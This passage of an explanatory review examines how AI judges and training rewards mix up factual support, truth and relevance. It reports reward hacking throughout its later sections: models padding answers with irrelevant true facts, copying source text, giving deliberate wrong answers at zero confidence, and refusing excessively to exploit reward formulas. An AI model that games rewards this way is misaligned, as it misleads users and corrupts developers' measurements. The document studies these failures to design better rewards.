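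The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 summaries that were not used to train the probes. The scores can be interpreted like kappa values, and a negative score means systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma's probe | Qwen's score | Qwen's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
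| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better than the judge's own score in seven of the eight cases, although its gains on relevance are small enough to be chance. The judge's score was better for consistency in Gemma.

Haldar and colleagues selected features separately on two halves of the training summaries. For the same criterion, the two selections overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen, where 1 would mean that the larger set contained all of the smaller one. For different criteria, the overlap fell to 0.62 in Gemma and 0.40 in Qwen. The judges therefore seem to represent consistency and relevance in partly separate ways, and some of the apparent confusion may arise when a judge turns its assessment into a number.

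The comparison gives the probes an advantage because they learned from expert ratings and the judges did not. Giving the judges' own outputs the same training narrowed the gap but did not close it. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that a judge uses these features when it scores. Automatic descriptions of Gemma's features referred to numbers and code, and nobody has identified a feature that means "this isn't in the source". The failure on fluency may come partly from the prompt, which asked for text with no formatting problems even though every summary was in lower case.

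### Human raters who confuse them too

People are the usual standard for checking AI judges, but untrained raters can confuse the same criteria. In SummEval, three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary. Haldar and colleagues note that the crowd workers rated the four criteria almost interchangeably while the experts kept them apart, and that the two AI judges resembled the experts more than the crowd. On fluency, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.39, almost as low as Gemma's. A judge that disagrees with crowd workers may therefore be making a distinction they missed.

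Assertive wording also skews how many factual errors raters perceive, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Raters may therefore miss false claims in an answer because it states them more confidently than its grounds allow.

*Plausibility as Failure*, by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), describes such confusion in more detail, though on a tiny sample. Three evaluators and two analysts, all members of the research team, assessed chatbot answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. The paper is also inconsistent about which chatbots it tested. Its results cover ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, but a summary table lists Claude and Copilot instead of the last two. The study can illustrate grading mistakes but can't show how common they are.

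In the first round, evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a long list of criteria and explained their scores. The analysts then compared the explanations with the criteria. Evaluators sometimes judged depth, or how thorough the answer looked, when they were supposed to be judging correctness, relevance or groundedness (support by sources). They also confused correctness with bias and consistency, and relevance with agreement and several other qualities. Oliveira and colleagues do not report anyone mistaking correctness, relevance and groundedness for one another.

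One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief" to be fully justified. Others gave good marks to long answers with many references, even when the references were weak or didn't open. Three evaluators rated the relevance of the same answer to a question about planning a train journey to a meeting. One gave the lowest score because the answer contained no timetable. Another noticed the same gap but gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment.

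In the last round, some questions were about things that do not exist. When asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI in education, Gemini correctly replied that no such charter existed, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this. They were academics who knew they were taking part in a study of chatbot errors, so a casual user would probably not have done better.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

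The best-tested remedy is to tell the judge which rule to apply. Valjakka and colleagues' truth prompt did better than their support prompt, but it was also longer and included a decision tree, so the extra guidance might explain the difference. To test this, they wrote a short and a structured version of each rule and had GPT-5-mini grade all 900 answers with each of the four prompts, which gave these kappas:

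| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Support rule | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Truth rule | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the rule made a large difference with either format. Adding structure to the truth rule made almost no difference, and adding it to the support rule lowered agreement, presumably because GPT-5-mini applied the unwanted rule more thoroughly. An even longer prompt, with instructions for unusual cases, gave no consistent improvement.

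The short truth prompt differs from the short support prompt in three ways. It defines a hallucination differently, drops the instruction to treat the reference as the truth and use no outside knowledge, and adds the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." The experiment made all three changes together, so it doesn't show how much the added sentence achieves alone, but the whole remedy takes a developer only a few lines of text.

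The truth rule doesn't work for every judge, and testing only simple cases can miss the failure. All seven judges passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so they could all follow the rule in principle. But when Llama 3 8B applied it to Mistral's real answers, it missed 117 of the 153 that the human had flagged.

Asking an AI judge for reasons before it scores has had more mixed results. In Hu and colleagues' early tests, GPT-3.5's average correlation with expert ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.52 when it analysed each summary before scoring it, but those analyses also included criteria other than the one being scored. Showing it examples of rated summaries lowered the correlation from 0.52 to 0.37 with one example and 0.49 with five.

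In their second round, Oliveira and colleagues simplified the human evaluators' task by removing the names of the criteria and leaving only plain questions, but the evaluators still mixed the criteria up. In the third, the form asked for a yes or no and a description of any errors. All three evaluators gave the same verdict on an answer about AI in Portuguese schools, but one thought it was out of date, another thought it was incomplete and the third thought it was off topic. The instructions and prompts also changed between rounds, so this was not a controlled test of the forms.

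Valjakka and colleagues' annotators, who had a written procedure and only one judgment to make, did much better. They read the question, picked out each specific claim in the answer, compared it with the reference, and looked it up if the reference didn't cover it. Under their protocol, a vague or incomplete answer was not a hallucination unless it contained something false. This rule keeps unhelpful answers from being counted as false, but it also lets "I am not sure" pass, so a benchmark that uses it needs a separate score for informativeness, as TruthfulQA has.

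Valjakka and colleagues also recommend checking any automatic judge against a small set of human labels before relying on it. The annotators must apply the rule the benchmark is meant to test. Two annotators who both used the support rule might agree almost perfectly, but a judge that matched them would still reject "31 March 1889".

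## What models learn from a reward that mixes the three

A benchmark that gives credit for true but irrelevant remarks will rank some models wrongly. The same grading does more damage as a training reward, because training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward measures only whether claims are supported, a response about a related subject can score as well as one that answers the question. It may even score higher, since general facts are often easier to get right than details about one person. Training then pushes the model towards irrelevant responses. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the training score without improving what it was meant to measure.

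*Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives an example from early experiments at Meta. When the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer was detailed and scored highly for factual precision, but it told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

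### A reward with three terms

The Meta researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions that call for facts, such as how a credit card's interest calculation works. During training, a program called VeriScore extracted the verifiable claims from each answer and checked them against web search results. If an answer contains T claims and the search supports F of them, then

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W.

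The first term is the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail, with each extra supported claim adding less than the one before. In the third, W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and of the judge's preference. A badly formatted answer gets a reward of −1.

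The researchers call the third term "answer relevance", but they instruct the judge to decide which answer follows the user's request better and has higher quality. They also tell the judge not to check any facts.

To find out what each term did, the researchers trained versions of the model with the terms weighted differently and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, preferred a version's answer to the original model's.

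| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

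The version in the third row has the highest precision and far more supported claims than the original model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. A developer who looked only at precision and detail would miss this and probably choose that version. When the researchers read its answers, they found that general statements, correct but less relevant to the question, had inflated both scores. Adding the relevance term to a reward for precision alone lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. The researchers chose the resulting model as their main one.

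"Precision" here means support found by web search, so a true claim that the search fails to support lowers the score as much as a false one.

The win rate is also an indirect measure of relevance. It should fall when a model's answers go off topic, but it could also fall because they become dull or badly organised. Part of the improvement in the fourth row was to be expected, because the relevance term rewards the model when one judge prefers its answer to the original model's, and the win rate measures how often a different judge does.

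A high win rate also does not show that an answer's claims have support. In the same study, GPT-4o preferred answers from QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason step by step, over answers from Qwen 2.5 32B in 68.0% of comparisons. Yet QwQ's precision was 38.3%, while Qwen 2.5's was 51.4%.

Because of the cost, no human checked any of these results. But the researchers used different models for the training reward and the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned one grader's quirks.

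### An independent test

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others. None substantially improved on the untrained model in a common set of tests. Their run of the Meta method used only about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it doesn't refute the published gains, but it is more informative about which behavior the reward encourages.

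One model, asked to write a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward and 0 for relevance. The model had been trained without the relevance term, but that term could have added at most 0.1 to any answer's reward. A focused biography with ten claims, eight of them supported, would get 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73 from the first term, or 0.83 in total with the judge's approval, which is still less than the answer about garden designers scored.

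The reward also discourages the model from stopping after an honest admission. "I have no information about him" presumably contains no verifiable claims, so it would score 0 ÷ 1 = 0. The facts about garden designers raised the score to 0.93. A reward that gives no credit for admitting ignorance can therefore teach a model to add irrelevant facts as well as to guess.

It is less clear how often this happens. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the full reward. But the figure was between 36% and 46% for every method that produced long answers, so there is no sign that this short training run made the problem worse. A language model assigned the labels, and where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

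The same audit shows how much measured support can differ from truth. Among claims on which the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for methods that produced long answers, nearly as much as the 23-point improvement the Meta researchers reported.

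### Support by copying

When a model has documents to work from, it can game a reward for support alone even more simply, by copying from them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5 9B with a reward equal to the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. Before training, the sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so it could easily raise its reward by copying more.

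The table shows what the model learned, and what happened when the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model or a penalty for copying. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
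|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Support, with a penalty for drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Support rose in every case and the answers got worse in every case. Penalising one shortcut made the model take another.

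Pham and colleagues had more success when they gave a sentence credit only if it was in the model's own words, added information beyond the question, and was supported by the passages. To do this, they multiplied the results of the three tests instead of adding them as the Meta reward does. They also judged each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gained nothing from the good sentences around it.

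Across four models and five sets of questions, training reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences of their own by a median of 46%. People confirmed the improvement for one model, finding 24.8% of its sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before.

This reward has gaps too. A close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing, and none of the three tests checks whether a sentence helps answer the question. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases an AI judge preferred the original model's refusal.

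### Rewards for stated confidence

Developers often train models on short-answer questions with the scoring that most benchmarks use, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining therefore never scores higher than guessing.

Many training methods make this worse by comparing several answers to the same question and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. Suppose six of a model's eight answers are "I don't know", one is a wrong guess and one is a lucky right guess. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. Training then reinforces the lucky guess and penalizes each "I don't know" exactly as much as the wrong guess.

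Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q alongside its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)².

As with any Brier penalty, the model does best to report its true probability p of being right. Its expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.81 on average, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. In theory, then, the model can become calibrated without becoming less accurate.

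The experiments with Qwen2.5 7B mostly support this. The researchers trained the model either on HotpotQA, after removing some of the passages needed for the answers, or on mathematics problems. They tested each version on similar questions and on other subjects. ECE is expected calibration error, where 0 is best.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
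|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the new training also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a figure. Asking the conventionally trained HotpotQA model for such an analysis only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing the analysis from the new model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

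The model remained poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. When Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers, at most one of which could be right, to the same question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later found a larger drop in accuracy. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.8% with the Brier penalty, compared with 56.9% with the right-or-wrong reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.1%, compared with 59.5%. Lee and Lee also had the models state their confidence in their reasoning, separately from their confidence in the answer. When the answer is right, their reward penalises a gap between the two figures, and when it is wrong, it penalises confidence in both. With this reward, accuracy recovered to 56.5% and 56.7% respectively, and calibration improved further. The model still reports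 both figures itself, though, and the reward doesn't independently check whether the reasoning was sound.

### Deliberate wrong answers and profitable refusals

The Brier penalty has to be combined with a reward for correctness. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried a reward for calibration alone with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, and accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets.

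Including both terms is not enough if the weights are wrong. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that reports its true probability expects to earn

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better to give up on hard questions. The table shows its accuracy on the version of HotpotQA with missing passages.

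| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

When trained with some of these flawed rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues count this as gaming because they want the model to try every question. A developer who wanted the model to abstain when its confidence was below 50% might welcome these answers, since the double penalty has the same break-even point as Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 50% threshold. But on one of the mathematics datasets, the double penalty reduced accuracy from about 53% to almost zero even on the easy problems, which is hard to defend as sensible caution.

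Even with equal weights, a correct answer with 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies this overlap as a source of unstable training and proposes a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

Rewarding refusals directly creates a similar problem. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, the published model refused 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because that measure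 leaves out refusals.

Refusing was probably the right response to most of those questions, since the original model could answer so few of them. The higher accuracy is not evidence that the model had learned more facts. The reward did not make refusal inevitable. In some of the team's runs, the model ended up refusing nearly everything, but refusals stayed near 0.2% in another run that used a lower learning rate and first trained the model on examples.

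### Separate terms for coverage and accuracy

Other researchers have tried to reward relevance by specifying what a good answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, start by sampling eight answers to each question from the original model. They extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia, and turn the supported ones into a checklist. During training, they compare each new answer with the checklist and compute

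- *recall*: the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly;
- *precision*: of the checklist facts that the answer either states correctly or contradicts, the share it states correctly.

Suppose a checklist has ten facts about the Eiffel Tower. An answer that gets six right, contradicts one and omits three has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.86. An answer with a single correct fact has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1. An answer about the properties of iron scores 0 on both. Recall therefore rewards relevance more directly than a judge's general preference does.

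A third term covers claims outside the checklist. A small model estimates whether each claim in the answer falls within what the original model reliably knows, and the reward uses the average. This term is closer to a test of warrant than of truth, because it is meant to stop the model from going beyond its knowledge. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format. Li and colleagues report that rewards based only on factual precision consistently lowered recall, and that their combined reward gave the best balance of precision and recall.

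The terms still add up to one number, so true statements about iron could raise the reward through the third term, though the length penalty limits how many are worth adding. The checklist contains only facts that the original model could already produce, so the model gets no recall credit for a relevant fact missing from all eight samples. The reward also has no term for stated confidence, so a model could express every claim with the same certainty.

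*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses irrelevant additions more directly. A model can game a reward for covering the points on a checklist by including a lot of material, so the paper adds a term that requires each part of the answer to be necessary and factually correct. The timing of a penalty can also matter. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, introduces its penalty for factual errors gradually and applies it in full only once the model reasons well enough about the task. A full penalty from the start might have taught the model to say very little.

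### The case for a single overall reward

Training requires combining the separate terms into one number, and the results can be sensitive to how they are weighted. In the Meta results, with all three terms in the reward, raising the weight on detail from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the win rate from 51.8% to 45.7%. Each new term also gives the model another measurement to exploit. It might be simpler to have a judge score the whole answer and decide how much each fault matters.

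An all-or-nothing reward also prevents a model from making up for a mistake by adding easy truths. An answer with nine supported claims and one false one has a precision of 90%, and adding forty easy truths raises this to 98%. Under an all-or-nothing reward, both answers would fail because of the false claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one such reward as sparse but robust. The reward checks an answer against retrieved text and penalises any factual inconsistency.

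An all-or-nothing reward creates a strong incentive to say less. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a twenty-claim answer passes only 36% of the time. The answer "It is a wrought-iron tower" would pass whatever the question was.

A reward based on a judge's overall preference would penalise that answer, but also reward whatever else pleases the judge. Human raters notice fewer errors in assertive answers. *Machine Bullshit* found that training for immediate user satisfaction made true but misleading statements and unverified claims more common.

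The better reason to keep the properties separate is that a developer can then see which one is getting worse. The Meta researchers could detect the drift towards irrelevant facts because they tracked the win rate separately from precision. Developers can measure the properties separately whatever reward they use in training.

When developers combine the measurements, making one a condition for reward can work better than adding them together. If relevance were required, the answer about garden designers would have received no reward for its score of 0.93 on supported facts. An admission of ignorance would then need its own reward, higher than that for a poor guess but lower than that for a good one, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule. Developers would also need a reliable judge of relevance. Amatya and colleagues audited one judge and found that nearly half of the claims it rejected were relevant,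 at least among those on which the annotators agreed.
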